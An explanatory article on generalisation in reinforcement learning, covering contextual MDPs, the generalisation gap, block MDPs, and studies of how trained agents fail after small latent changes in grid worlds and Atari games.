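# Generalisation in reinforcement learning: robustness to small latent changes compared with meta-learning over task distributions

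## What can differ between the environments an agent trains in and those it is tested in?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot arm. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to maximise its total reward. For years most researchers tested an agent in the same environment it had trained in, and many agents that did well there failed when the environment changed slightly. An agent generalises when it does well in environments that differ from its training ones. That definition leaves open what may differ and how much practice the agent gets in the new environment before its score counts.

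### States, actions and observations

The standard mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The starting state is drawn from a distribution $p$. At every time step, the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent picks an action $a$. A rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$, called the dynamics, then gives the next state $s'$, sometimes with an element of chance, and a reward function $R$ gives the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

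The agent's policy $\pi$ is its rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end. The return is the total reward in that run, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Irpan and Song (2019) note in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that researchers often train with $\gamma$ below 1 but measure performance with $\gamma = 1$, so that the return is a plain sum.

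Many agents don't observe the state directly. A robot, for example, gets camera images rather than the position of every object. Underlying quantities such as an object's position or colour are latent variables, which together make up the latent state. The observation function $\phi$ turns the latent state into what the agent receives. In a video game, this is the renderer, which turns positions into pixels. An MDP with such a function added is a partially observable MDP. If a single observation does not determine the latent state, the policy may need a memory of earlier ones.

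### A room with a key and an exit

As a small example, suppose a room is a grid of 8 by 8 cells. The 28 border cells are wall, and an agent, a key and an exit occupy different cells among the 36 inside. The wall has one of 10 colours, so there are 36 × 35 × 34 × 10 = 428,400 starting configurations. At each step the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into the wall leaves it where it was. It picks up the key by stepping onto it. Reaching the exit with the key earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode; otherwise the episode ends after 100 steps with no reward. With $\gamma = 1$, the average return is the fraction of episodes in which the agent succeeds.

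Eight numbers describe the room at any moment: a row and a column each for the agent, the key and the exit, the wall's colour, and whether the agent is carrying the key. Instead of these numbers, the agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which is 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. Minigrid, a widely used library of grid worlds, produces images of this kind, with a default tile of 8 pixels a side for each cell, according to the *Action Bonus* page of the Farama Foundation's documentation.

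A small change in the room's latent state can change the image a little or a lot. Moving the key to another cell alters two tiles, or at most 384 of the image's 12,288 numbers. Repainting the wall changes a single latent variable and doesn't affect how to reach the exit, but it can alter 5,376 numbers, nearly half the image. Each image comes from exactly one latent state, which makes the room a block MDP.

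### Where a context can enter

Studying generalisation requires a family of environments and a label that distinguishes its members. The label is called the context, written $\theta$, and the family is called a contextual MDP. Assaf Hallak, Dotan Di Castro and Shie Mannor introduced this formalism in 2015. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the definition that much later work has adopted in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the full state as a pair, the underlying state and the context, and require the context to stay fixed within an episode. A distribution over contexts determines how often each environment appears. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with levels generated from a random seed, the seed is the context and each game is one contextual MDP.

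The context can enter at four places. An episode in context $\theta$ runs as follows:

$$s_0 \sim p_\theta, \qquad o_t = \phi_\theta(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim T_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad r_t = R_\theta(s_t, a_t)$$

Only the set of available actions stays the same. Kirk and colleagues sorted 55 test environments by which of the other four components their contexts alter. The table gives an example of each kind of change in the room, with the number of environments they found that have it.

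| What varies | Training rooms | Test rooms | Environments with this variation (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state $p$ | The key starts in the left half | The key starts in the right half | 42 |
| Observation function $\phi$ | Normal brightness | The renderer halves every pixel value | 29 |
| Reward $R$ | 1 for reaching the exit with the key | 1 for reaching the exit without the key | 20 |
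| Dynamics $T$ | Each move covers one cell | On a slippery floor, a move has a 20% chance of covering a second cell | 19 |

The counts add up to more than 55 because 34 of the environments vary in several ways at once. Only one varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone. Kirk and colleagues attribute this mostly to engineering effort, because it is easier to change the appearance or layout of a simulated world than to build a simulator with adjustable physics, and a new reward also requires a way to tell the agent what to do. Researchers still choose the easier variations. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (2026), for example, tests generalisation in Minigrid by changing the map size and starting positions.

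A test's result depends a good deal on the kind of variation it contains. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) re-examined published scores for simulated robot-hand tasks. One image-based method, PIE-G, succeeded about 86% of the time in training (a figure they read off the published learning curve), 60% after a severe change of colours and 16% after a severe change of camera view. A second method, SGQN, started at about 89% but did worse after the colour change (32%) than after the camera change (51%). Calling either method "robust to visual change" would therefore be too broad.

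The categories are less distinct than the table suggests, because they depend on what one counts as part of the state. Kirk and colleagues classify changes of object colour as changes to the observation function. Wibowo and colleagues treat a colour that stays fixed through an episode as part of the starting state, and keep the observation function for things like the camera's position. Both approaches are workable. In the room, the wall's colour is a latent variable, so a new colour changes the starting state, not the renderer.

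Changes in layout raise the same difficulty. *Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026) splits the context differently, into behavioural rules (what an action does) and their physical realisation (where the walls are). If someone adds a wall across the middle of the room, the rule "move one cell if the next cell is free" still holds. The dynamics are unchanged if the latent state includes the wall's position. Otherwise they have changed, because the same state and action can now lead to a different next state.

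Whether a set of configurations counts as one environment or many depends on how the problem is described. The 428,400 configurations can be treated as the possible starting states of a single MDP, or as 428,400 contexts with one starting state each. Irpan and Song call this choice subjective and point out that it gives "memorisation" two levels. An agent may memorise a few configurations and fail on the rest, or it may handle every configuration of one room and fail when the floor becomes slippery.

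### The generalisation gap

Suppose the agent trains on $n$ contexts $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, sampled at random from the family, and write $R_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $\theta$. Irpan and Song define the generalisation gap as the mean return over the sample minus the expected return over the whole family:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\theta_i}(\pi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[R_\theta(\pi)\big]$$

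Under Procgen's standard protocol, an agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels. A similar test in the room would treat each starting configuration as a context and train the agent on 200 of them, fewer than one in 2,000. If the agent then succeeded in 95% of its training configurations and 60% of all configurations (invented figures), the generalisation gap would be 0.35.

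A small generalisation gap does not show that an agent is good, since one that moves at random does equally badly everywhere and has a gap of about zero. If the test contexts are harder or easier than the training ones, or give rewards on another scale, the gap also mixes that difference with any failure to generalise. Kirk and colleagues still see a use for the gap in choosing an algorithm for a new setting. Benchmark tasks rarely resemble the job an agent will eventually do, so someone might accept a lower test score in exchange for a smaller gap, because performance in the new setting should then be closer to performance in training. They advise reporting the test return first and the gap beside it, which seems right because the gap helps to explain a test score but cannot replace it.

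### Inside and outside the training range

The formula assumes that training and test contexts come from the same distribution, but a test can also use contexts outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues illustrate the options with a simulator that has two settings, friction and gravity. During training, one setting varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 is interpolation, because the agent has trained on such values. They call a test with both at 0.5 combinatorial interpolation, because the agent has trained on each value but not on both together. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 is extrapolation, because both values lie outside the training range.

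The slippery floor works the same way. If the chance of sliding varied from 0 to 20% in training, then testing at 10% is interpolation and testing at 50% is extrapolation. Interpolation doesn't apply to the 10 named wall colours, because they have no order. If the wall was red whenever the key started on the left and blue whenever it started on the right, swapping the colours tests a new combination, while a green wall tests a new value. Kirk and colleagues rank a new value on an unordered factor as the hardest case. They see no reason to expect standard methods to extrapolate correctly to entirely unseen values without prior knowledge, assumptions about the variation, or a chance to adapt.

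Experimenters can test a specific change, such as making the floor of a level more slippery, only if the benchmark lets them control that setting. When a random seed generates the whole level, they can choose only how many seeds to train on. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses environments with adjustable settings. It varies only the dynamics and has three separate sets of contexts, for training, testing inside the training range and testing outside it.

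Whether a change takes an agent outside its training range can depend as much on what the agent observes as on what changes in the world. Mesbah and Wu trained two algorithms to predict the next state in a single room of a grid world, froze them, and then shifted the room by 26 or 39 cells without altering its layout or rules. Prediction errors rose when the observation contained absolute coordinates, which had moved outside the training range, but stayed much lower when it contained distances to the nearest obstacles. The distances were designed to be insensitive to such shifts, so this result is close to a best case. Mesbah and Wu also measured prediction error rather than return.

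The distinction also applies to agents built on language models. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the easy tasks of a simulated shopping site. Its score on the site's hard tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5. When they trained the same model in one environment and tested it in four others, its average score in those four changed by between −3.2 and +6.7 points, depending on the training environment. The unfamiliar environments also had different actions, so a contextual MDP cannot describe this second test.

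### Testing at once or after practice

A test is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training and no practice episodes in the new environment. Kirk and colleagues allow the policy a memory, so an agent can notice during its first episode that the floor is slippery and walk more carefully for the rest of it. The agent is not allowed to carry anything over from one test episode to the next.

Some changes make a zero-shot test unfair. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a minimal example. The context is 0 or 1, the action is 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An agent that cannot observe the context cannot know which action is better, however long it has trained. If it can try one action and see the reward, it knows which action is better from then on. The room's reward variation is similar, because the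 image does not show whether reaching the exit earns a reward with the key or without it, but a couple of practice episodes would. Irpan and Song's requirement of "unchanged optimality" would exclude such cases from a zero-shot benchmark.

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent over many tasks so that it learns to adapt quickly to a new one, and its tests include the agent's practice on the new task. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe a trial as a run of several episodes in the same task, of which the first $K$ do not count towards the score. If $K = 0$, every episode counts from the first step. An agent's adaptation budget is the number of steps or episodes it may spend before its score counts.

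An agent's performance just after its environment changes, before it has learned from the change, does not always indicate how well it will recover with further learning. Wibowo and colleagues measured the two separately by changing a grid world and letting three standard algorithms, including DQN and PPO, continue learning in it. When the obstacles began to move, DQN returned almost to its earlier level, but PPO recovered little. This change harmed PPO more than any other.

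### Two framings

In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) distinguishes new observations under the same dynamics from new tasks, in which reward, observations or dynamics may vary. Combining this distinction with the question of practice gives two framings.

In the latent-change framing, an agent generalises if it acts well immediately after a few latent variables change while the dynamics stay fixed. It receives only high-dimensional observations, such as the 12,288 numbers in the room's image.

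In the task-distribution framing, an agent generalises if it does well on new tasks from a family whose parameters vary, including the dynamics and reward. It usually has a limited period to adapt and work out which task it is facing.

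## Why should generalisation mean surviving a small change in a few latent variables?

The case for the latent-change framing is spread across several papers, and no single text sets it out in full. The combined argument is that a few latent variables generate observations with thousands of dimensions, and the rules linking those variables stay the same from one environment to the next. An agent that has learned the rules should therefore cope when a few variables take new values.

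### The steps of the argument

Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, observe that agents in real applications often receive complex, high-dimensional observations although the underlying dynamics are comparatively simple. This is true of the room, where eight numbers generate the 12,288 that the agent observes. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) proposes a stronger version, in which the fast-changing part of the state consists of a few objects and their relations and holds about as much information as one sentence. For the room, that sentence might be "the key is one cell to the right and the exit is in the top corner". The proposal draws on a theory of human attention, so it is more a suggestion about how to build agents than a finding about environments.

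The claim that the rules persist comes from research on causality. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, treat the world as a set of separate mechanisms and expect many of them to behave similarly across tasks and environments. In symbols, let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the variables and let $\mathrm{PA}_i$ be the direct causes of $z_i$. Then

$$p(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i)$$

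and each factor on the right is one mechanism. Their Sparse Mechanism Shift hypothesis holds that a change of environment usually alters only a few factors. In the room, a new rule for picking up the key would alter the factor for "carrying the key" and leave the factor for the agent's position alone. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) describes the practical benefit: a causal model needs new data only for the parts that changed, whereas a model that ignores the causal structure needs retuning throughout.

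The hypothesis allows some change in the rules, so it is weaker than the latent-change framing, which keeps the dynamics fixed. It is also an assumption, and *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) builds it into a method for data such as social surveys. Before any data arrive, the method gives each mechanism a small expected probability, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, of having changed in a new domain. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 9$, for example, that probability would be 10%.

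In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) draw the conclusion most directly. They built variations of Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks, that rearranged the objects but kept the dynamics. They reasoned that a program that had correctly learned the dynamics from one variation could in theory play the others perfectly by planning. Their program, the Schema Network, learns small cause-and-effect rules about objects and works backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. They compared it with A3C, a standard algorithm that learns a policy without a model of the dynamics. Neither program trained on the variations before the test. The table gives average scores per episode.

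| Variation of Breakout | Schema Network | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 41.4 | 0.6 | 11.1 |
| Extra wall in the middle | 35.2 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| Bricks reappear in random places | 21.4 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −0.1 | −39.4 | −17.5 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on the standard layout, so moving the paddle did not lower its score. This fits the argument but doesn't test its hardest step, recovering the latent variables, because the Schema Network received a list of objects and their attributes instead of an image. The comparison is also unfair to A3C, which had only 200,000 frames of training, under 1% of the 25 million steps in Procgen's protocol. Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the standard layout, so we can't tell from the table how far its score fell.

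An agent can earn full return in training without learning the rules. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, although bringing in more storks would not lead to more babies. If the room's wall was red in training whenever the key started on the left, the policy "go left when the wall is red" would rely on the same kind of correlation, and it would stop working if someone repainted the wall.

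### Why distance in pixels misleads

From here on, $\gamma = 0.99$, so a shorter route earns a higher return. Each wall cell takes up 192 numbers in the room's image, so repainting all 28 can change 44% of the image, but the best action in every position stays the same.

Moving the key alters only two cells, about 3% of the image, but can turn a good action into a bad one. Say the key is one cell up and one cell to the right of the agent. The agent can reach it in two steps by going either up or right first. If the key moves down one cell, going right reaches it in one step, while going up first takes three.

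So the repainting, which should make no difference, alters 14 times as many numbers in the image as moving the key, which does matter. The number of changed pixels doesn't depend on how far the key moves, because moving it across the whole room also alters only two cells. An agent that treated images as similar when few of their pixels differed might get lost after the repainting and keep going up after the key had moved. Both changes are small in latent terms, since each alters one of the eight latent variables, though counting variables is also a rough measure.

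The agent cannot repaint the wall or change the cell where the key starts. If it always trained from one starting configuration, it would never encounter either of the changed rooms, however much it explored. In his lecture slides, the computer scientist Michael Littman ranks tests by how demanding they are. The least demanding tests use situations that the agent's own policy leads to, and the next use situations that other actions would lead to. The most demanding use states that the agent could never have reached, which an experimenter creates by editing the latent state.

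### Same action or same rule?

Researchers often call the property that the agent needs here "invariance", but the word covers two different demands. Let $u$ stand for the latent variables that matter to the task and $v$ for those that don't. After a change in $v$ alone, the agent should choose the same action as before:

$$\pi(\phi(u, v)) = \pi(\phi(u, v'))$$

After a change in $u$, the agent should keep the same rule $f$ for choosing, and the rule may well give a different action:

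$$\pi(\phi(u, v)) = f(u), \qquad \pi(\phi(u', v)) = f(u'), \qquad \text{often with } f(u) \neq f(u')$$

Repainting the wall tests the same-action demand, and moving the key tests the same-rule demand. An agent that always goes right meets the same-action demand but is useless. More realistically, an agent that had memorised a route through one configuration of the room could pass any number of repainting tests and fail as soon as the key moved. The Breakout variations are like moving the key because, as Kansky and colleagues point out, the new layouts require different policies for a high score even though the dynamics are similar.

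Someone still has to decide which variables belong in $v$. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) uses bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same expected reward and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. For the paper's example of a robot washing dishes in a kitchen, the positions of the dishes and the dirt on them matter, but the wallpaper doesn't. In the room, states that differ only in wall colour are bisimilar, so the 428,400 starting configurations form 42,840 groups.

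A variable can matter without affecting the reward directly. In CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward. Zhang and colleagues note that predicting the return also requires the two velocities, because they determine later positions and angles. The key's position in the room matters in the same way. The reward depends on whether the agent reaches the exit carrying the key, and the key's position determines how the agent can get it.

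Colour is irrelevant in the room only because of how the task works. In another of Kansky and colleagues' Breakout tests, hitting a brick of any of six colours earned a point, and hitting a brick of either of two other colours lost one. An agent that had learned to ignore colour would do badly there. A single picture of the room doesn't show that the wall's colour is irrelevant, so the agent must learn this from rooms of several colours, or its designer must build it in. Zhang and colleagues accept that one training environment may not be enough to identify the smallest set of variables that matter.

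### Block MDPs and the value of shared structure

The block MDP, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes the argument precise. It has a finite set of latent states and an observation function that may be random, so one state can produce many different images. Each image can come from only one state, so the images form non-overlapping blocks, one for each state. A correct decoder therefore exists, meaning a function that maps each image to its latent state.

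Zhang and colleagues extend the definition to a family of environments that share latent states, dynamics and reward but each have their own observation function. An image that can occur in two environments must come from the same latent state in both. We can describe the room this way by removing the wall's colour from the latent state and letting each colour define an observation function. The latent state then has seven numbers, and the family has ten environments.

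Zhang and colleagues expect stronger guarantees from this setting than from general multi-task learning. If tasks can differ in any way, each training task is one piece of evidence about what other tasks are like, and theoretical bounds on an agent's error in new tasks depend on the number of training tasks, which is usually small compared with the number of samples from each task. If all the environments share one latent structure, every step in any of them is evidence about the same dynamics. They argue that the bounds can then shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the total number of samples over all environments. With ten wall colours and 100,000 steps in each, $n$ is one million and $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.001. If only the ten environments counted, the same formula would give about 0.32.

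They also bound the error that a learned model of the dynamics makes in a new environment:

$$\text{error in the new environment} \;\le\; \delta + 2L\,W$$

Here $\delta$ is the model's expected error in the training environment, $L$ limits how sharply the next state can vary with the present one, and $W$ is the distance between the distributions of decoded states in the two environments. If the wall changes colour but the agent still decodes every image correctly and behaves as before, $W$ is zero and the change adds no error. If the key also starts in places where it never was in training, $W$ is positive and the guarantee weakens. The theorem therefore gives a stronger guarantee for changes the agent should ignore than for changes it must respond to.

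The bound assumes a decoder that works in both environments but doesn't address how the agent gets one. Zhang and colleagues say that the problem becomes arbitrarily hard if every environment produces images unlike those of any other. Amortila and colleagues show that it can be hard even in a single environment. They asked whether a problem that an agent can learn efficiently from latent states can also be learned efficiently from observations, when the agent must choose a decoder from a set $\Phi$ of candidates. "Efficiently" means that the number of episodes grows at most polynomially in the number that the latent problem needs and in $\log|\Phi|$. They found that it can when the latent states are few enough to list in a table, but not for most of the broader classes that theorists study. Efficient learning can be impossible even when the agent knows the latent dynamics in advance, if those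 dynamics involve chance. Part of the difficulty is that the agent needs a good decoder to explore the latent states, but must explore them to learn a good decoder.

Irpan and Song construct an extreme case in which the observation function scrambles the latent state like a cryptographic hash. The agent knows which latent state earns the reward but can't tell which state it is in. It can easily predict its next observation and memorise winning moves for each training environment. But to succeed in new environments it must undo the hash, which takes more than a polynomial number of samples. Simple rules underneath the observations therefore don't guarantee that an agent can learn to use them.

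Images don't account for every failure either. *generalization mysteries*, a set of slides on Song's website, points to overfitting in grid worlds where the agent receives no images, and offers the opinion that researchers have no clear conceptual framework for why it happens.

### One policy for every environment

Irpan and Song approach generalisation through benchmark design. Their principle of unchanged optimality requires that a single policy be optimal in every training and test environment. They compare reinforcement learning with image classification, where researchers often enlarge a collection of photographs by flipping them or changing their brightness. A photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog" after these changes. Because each photograph has only one correct label, a function that gets every label right always exists, and the learner's task is to find it. In reinforcement learning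 there may be no such function, because the same observation can call for different actions in different environments.

Mirroring the image illustrates the difference. Suppose the renderer in a test room mirrors the image, and the agent, key and exit each look the same when mirrored. When the image shows the key to the agent's right, the key is actually to its left. A policy that uses only the current image can't be optimal in both the normal and the mirrored room, even though the latent states, dynamics and reward are the same. The mirrored room also violates the block MDP's condition that an image come from the same latent state in every room.

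Irpan and Song use gravity as an example. In many simulated robot tasks, the agent receives the position and velocity of each joint. Gravity affects acceleration, which a single reading of position and velocity does not reveal. If gravity varies between environments, a policy without memory can't be optimal in both low and high gravity, so the policy with the highest average return will be a compromise. They grant that a compromise may be enough when the aim is robustness. But they object that many theoretical analyses assume training finds an optimum, and in this case the optimum for the training set is no longer the desired policy.

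Fixed dynamics and unchanged optimality are separate conditions, and the room can satisfy either without the other:

| | One policy is optimal in every room | No policy without a memory is optimal in every room |
|---|---|---|
| **Dynamics fixed** | The wall has a new colour | The renderer mirrors the image |
| **Dynamics vary** | Each move has a hidden chance of failing, which differs between rooms | "Left" and "right" swap their effects, with no visible sign |

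When moves sometimes fail, the shortest route is still the best, whatever the chance of failure. The two cases in the right-hand column, a mirrored renderer and swapped controls, both make the agent move left in the image when it chooses "right". If every starting configuration is as likely as its mirror image, the agent's observations and rewards have the same distribution in both rooms. No amount of practice would let the agent tell the rooms apart, even though only the swapped controls change the dynamics.

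The designer's description of the latent state therefore partly determines whether the dynamics are fixed. Whether the same policy stays optimal depends on what the agent can observe, which seems to matter more for a zero-shot test. An agent with memory would discover either change after one sideways move and lose at most two steps.

### When the physics changes

One objection to the latent-change framing is that real physics varies. Floors get wet, bearings wear, and a robot arm that has practised with an empty cup must lift a full one. Packer, Gao and colleagues built a benchmark around such changes. They varied the parameters of simple control tasks and tested algorithms that do not keep learning during the test. In Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter #31* (2018), a contributor identified as Richard worried that the benchmark measured something more like robustness to perturbations than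 the ability to recombine familiar parts.

That worry applies at least as well to a repainted wall. It applies less to a test that pairs a red wall with a key on the right, because that combination is new. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* uses the term "systematic generalisation" for success on new combinations, including those that the training distribution could never produce. A small latent change may or may not create a new combination, so its size alone does not settle whether coping with it counts as generalisation.

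A defender of the framing can reply to the objection about physics by treating friction as one more latent variable. Take a box that slides across a floor at speed $v$. With friction coefficient $\mu$, gravitational acceleration $g$ and time step $\Delta t$, its next speed, as long as it keeps moving, is

$$v' = v - \mu g\,\Delta t$$

With $g$ = 9.8 m/s² and steps of 0.1 seconds, the box loses 0.196 m/s per step if $\mu = 0.2$ and 0.392 m/s if $\mu = 0.4$. The two floors have different dynamics if the latent state is $v$ alone, but if it also includes $\mu$, one rule covers both floors and only the value of $\mu$ has changed. Kansky and colleagues' model allows objects to have latent attributes such as "bounciness" or "magnetism", although the objects in their experiments had only attributes that the program could observe.

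This reply creates a difficulty, because the speed at one moment does not reveal $\mu$. One observation now fits many latent states, so the problem is no longer a block MDP. The agent needs some other sign of the friction. Irpan states this requirement in *Recent RL Papers I've Worked On*: "if you change the dynamics, make this observable to your policy". The floor might shine when it is wet, or the agent might remember two successive speeds and calculate $\mu = (v - v')/(g\,\Delta t)$. A drop from 2 m/s to 1.804 m/s over 0.1 s gives $\mu = 0.2$.

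One can treat any difference between two environments as the value of a hidden variable, even swapped controls or a new reward, and every family of environments then has fixed dynamics. The latent-change framing therefore excludes some families only if the agent can read the variables from its observations and only a few of them change at once. For example, an agent can see a worn joint sagging in the camera image, but it can't tell how much a closed box weighs, at least until it tries to lift it.

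## Do trained agents survive such changes?

Many trained agents don't survive such changes. In video games and on robots, changing one or two latent variables has repeatedly ruined policies that were close to perfect in training. Other changes that look just as drastic did little harm, so the size of a change is a poor predictor of how much harm it does.

### Editing the state of Amidar

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) tested this on Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a track of 88 line segments, scores the first time it covers each one, and loses if it touches any of five enemies. The researchers wrote their own version of the game so they could edit its latent state before play began. Their agent, an improved form of DQN, received only greyscale images of the latest four frames. It trained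 for about 50 million actions, always from the same starting position.

The paper, which Littman co-authored, names the three levels of test from his slides after the states they use: on-policy (the agent's own policy leads there), off-policy (only other actions lead there) and unreachable. One reason it gives for testing in unreachable states is that an agent with a large enough table could visit every reachable state during training and store the best action for each. It would pass any test on reachable states without having generalised.

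The team created off-policy states by letting people or other trained agents play the first part of the game, or by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions. They created unreachable states by making one of five edits. The last column of the table gives the score of a separate agent trained with the edit in place, as a share of the normal agent's score in the normal game.

| Edit before play | Size of the edit | Score after training with the edit |
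|---|---|---|
| Fill in segments | 1 to 4 of the 88 | 77% |
| Move the player's start | Any free tile not next to an enemy | 90% |
| Add a segment | 1 | 94% |
| Move an enemy along its path | 1 to 20 steps | 74% |
| Remove enemies | 1 to 4 of the 5 | 14% |

All five edits leave the dynamics unchanged, as long as the latent state includes the shape of the track. Witty and colleagues treated a new movement rule for the enemies as a separate problem because it changes the dynamics.

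In one example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward by about a factor of ten, although it left the player with less to do. Across the experiments, filled segments and a new starting position reduced performance the most. The agent mostly stood still and often lost without covering any segment. Agents trained on the edited games reached 77% and 90% of the normal score, so the games themselves were not too hard. Agents trained with enemies removed reached 14%, which is puzzling and makes a poor benchmark for that edit.

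DQN chooses actions by estimating the return it can expect. The team compared this estimate, $\hat v(s)$, with the return that the agent went on to earn, $v_\pi(s)$:

$$\text{value error} = \hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

In the normal game, the errors in the agent's value estimates were small and centred on zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the agent always overestimated, and it did so most where it scored worst. Anyone monitoring the estimates would therefore have expected the agent to do well when it was failing.

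### Does training on more levels help?

Training that always starts from the same position does little to make an agent learn anything general, so Amidar was a severe test. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) instead varied the number of training levels. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far end of the level (a later variant moves the coin). The game generates each level from a random seed, so the layout changes while the rules stay the same.

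*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels, and one more agent on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each, then tested them all on new levels. Agents with fewer than about 4,000 training levels did much better in training than in the test, and some gap remained even with 16,000. The agent with unlimited levels did best on the test. By this standard, the 200 levels in Procgen's protocol are very few.

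An agent can have a high average return and still fail catastrophically in rare cases, which may matter more than the average for a robot near people. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied such failures in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, using grid worlds that contain a fatal hazard. Agents that performed perfectly in the training environments could still run into the hazard in unseen ones, and some catastrophes remained after training on as many as 1,000 environments.

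A new seed changes many latent variables at once, so neither study can show which of them caused a failure. Identifying the cause requires changing one variable at a time, as the Amidar experiments did.

### Thirty-two altered Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) did this on a much larger scale. The team's tool, HackAtari, overwrites chosen values in a game's memory while the game runs. It offers more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, most of which make the game easier or only change how it looks. The team chose easier versions because a failure on a harder game might only reflect the added difficulty.

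The study tested DQN, two of its descendants (M-DQN and i-DQN), C51, PPO and IMPALA on 32 variations of 17 games. Each agent first trained on the original game for 200 million frames, about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second. It then played 30 episodes of each variation with no further training.

The table shows 12 of the variations for PPO and IMPALA. IMPALA uses a more elaborate network than the other agents. Each cell gives the score in the original game, then the score in the variation. The agents' scores are averages that leave out the best and worst quarters of episodes. People played only one variation of each game.

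| Game and variation | Dynamics | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: all bricks red | Fixed | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | – |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | Fixed | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing: player red | Fixed | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Boxing: fighters swap places | Fixed | 99 → 57 | 94 → 94 | – |
| River Raid: new colours | Fixed | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | – |
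| Space Invaders: shields 3 pixels to the right | Fixed | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | Fixed, if the maze is part of the state | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | Changed | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong: opponent freezes after each shot | Changed | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | Changed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
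| River Raid: shooting only when necessary | Changed | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stand still | Changed | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 | – |

The agents also failed when the colours changed but the dynamics stayed the same. Painting the player red in Boxing eliminated PPO's lead as completely as removing every danger in Kangaroo eliminated its score. In River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river, all five algorithms tested scored between 234 and 721 points with the new colours, less than the 1,476 scored by an agent that pressed buttons at random.

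A change in dynamics can also raise an agent's score. In Star Gunner, IMPALA's score rose fivefold and DQN's fourfold when the flying enemies stopped moving.

In Pong, the computer's paddle normally follows the ball, so the paddle's height is a good clue to the ball's height. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that agents rely on this clue. HackAtari removes it by holding the opponent still while the ball travels towards the agent. DQN fell from winning by 19 points to losing by 15, even though the change should make the game easier because the opponent can't prepare for the next shot.

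Agents may fail for a different reason in Kangaroo. The player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to her baby but can also earn points by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues note that agents prioritise fighting enemies over the rescue. An agent that had learned mainly to fight would have nothing to do once the monkeys were gone, however well it recognised the scene.

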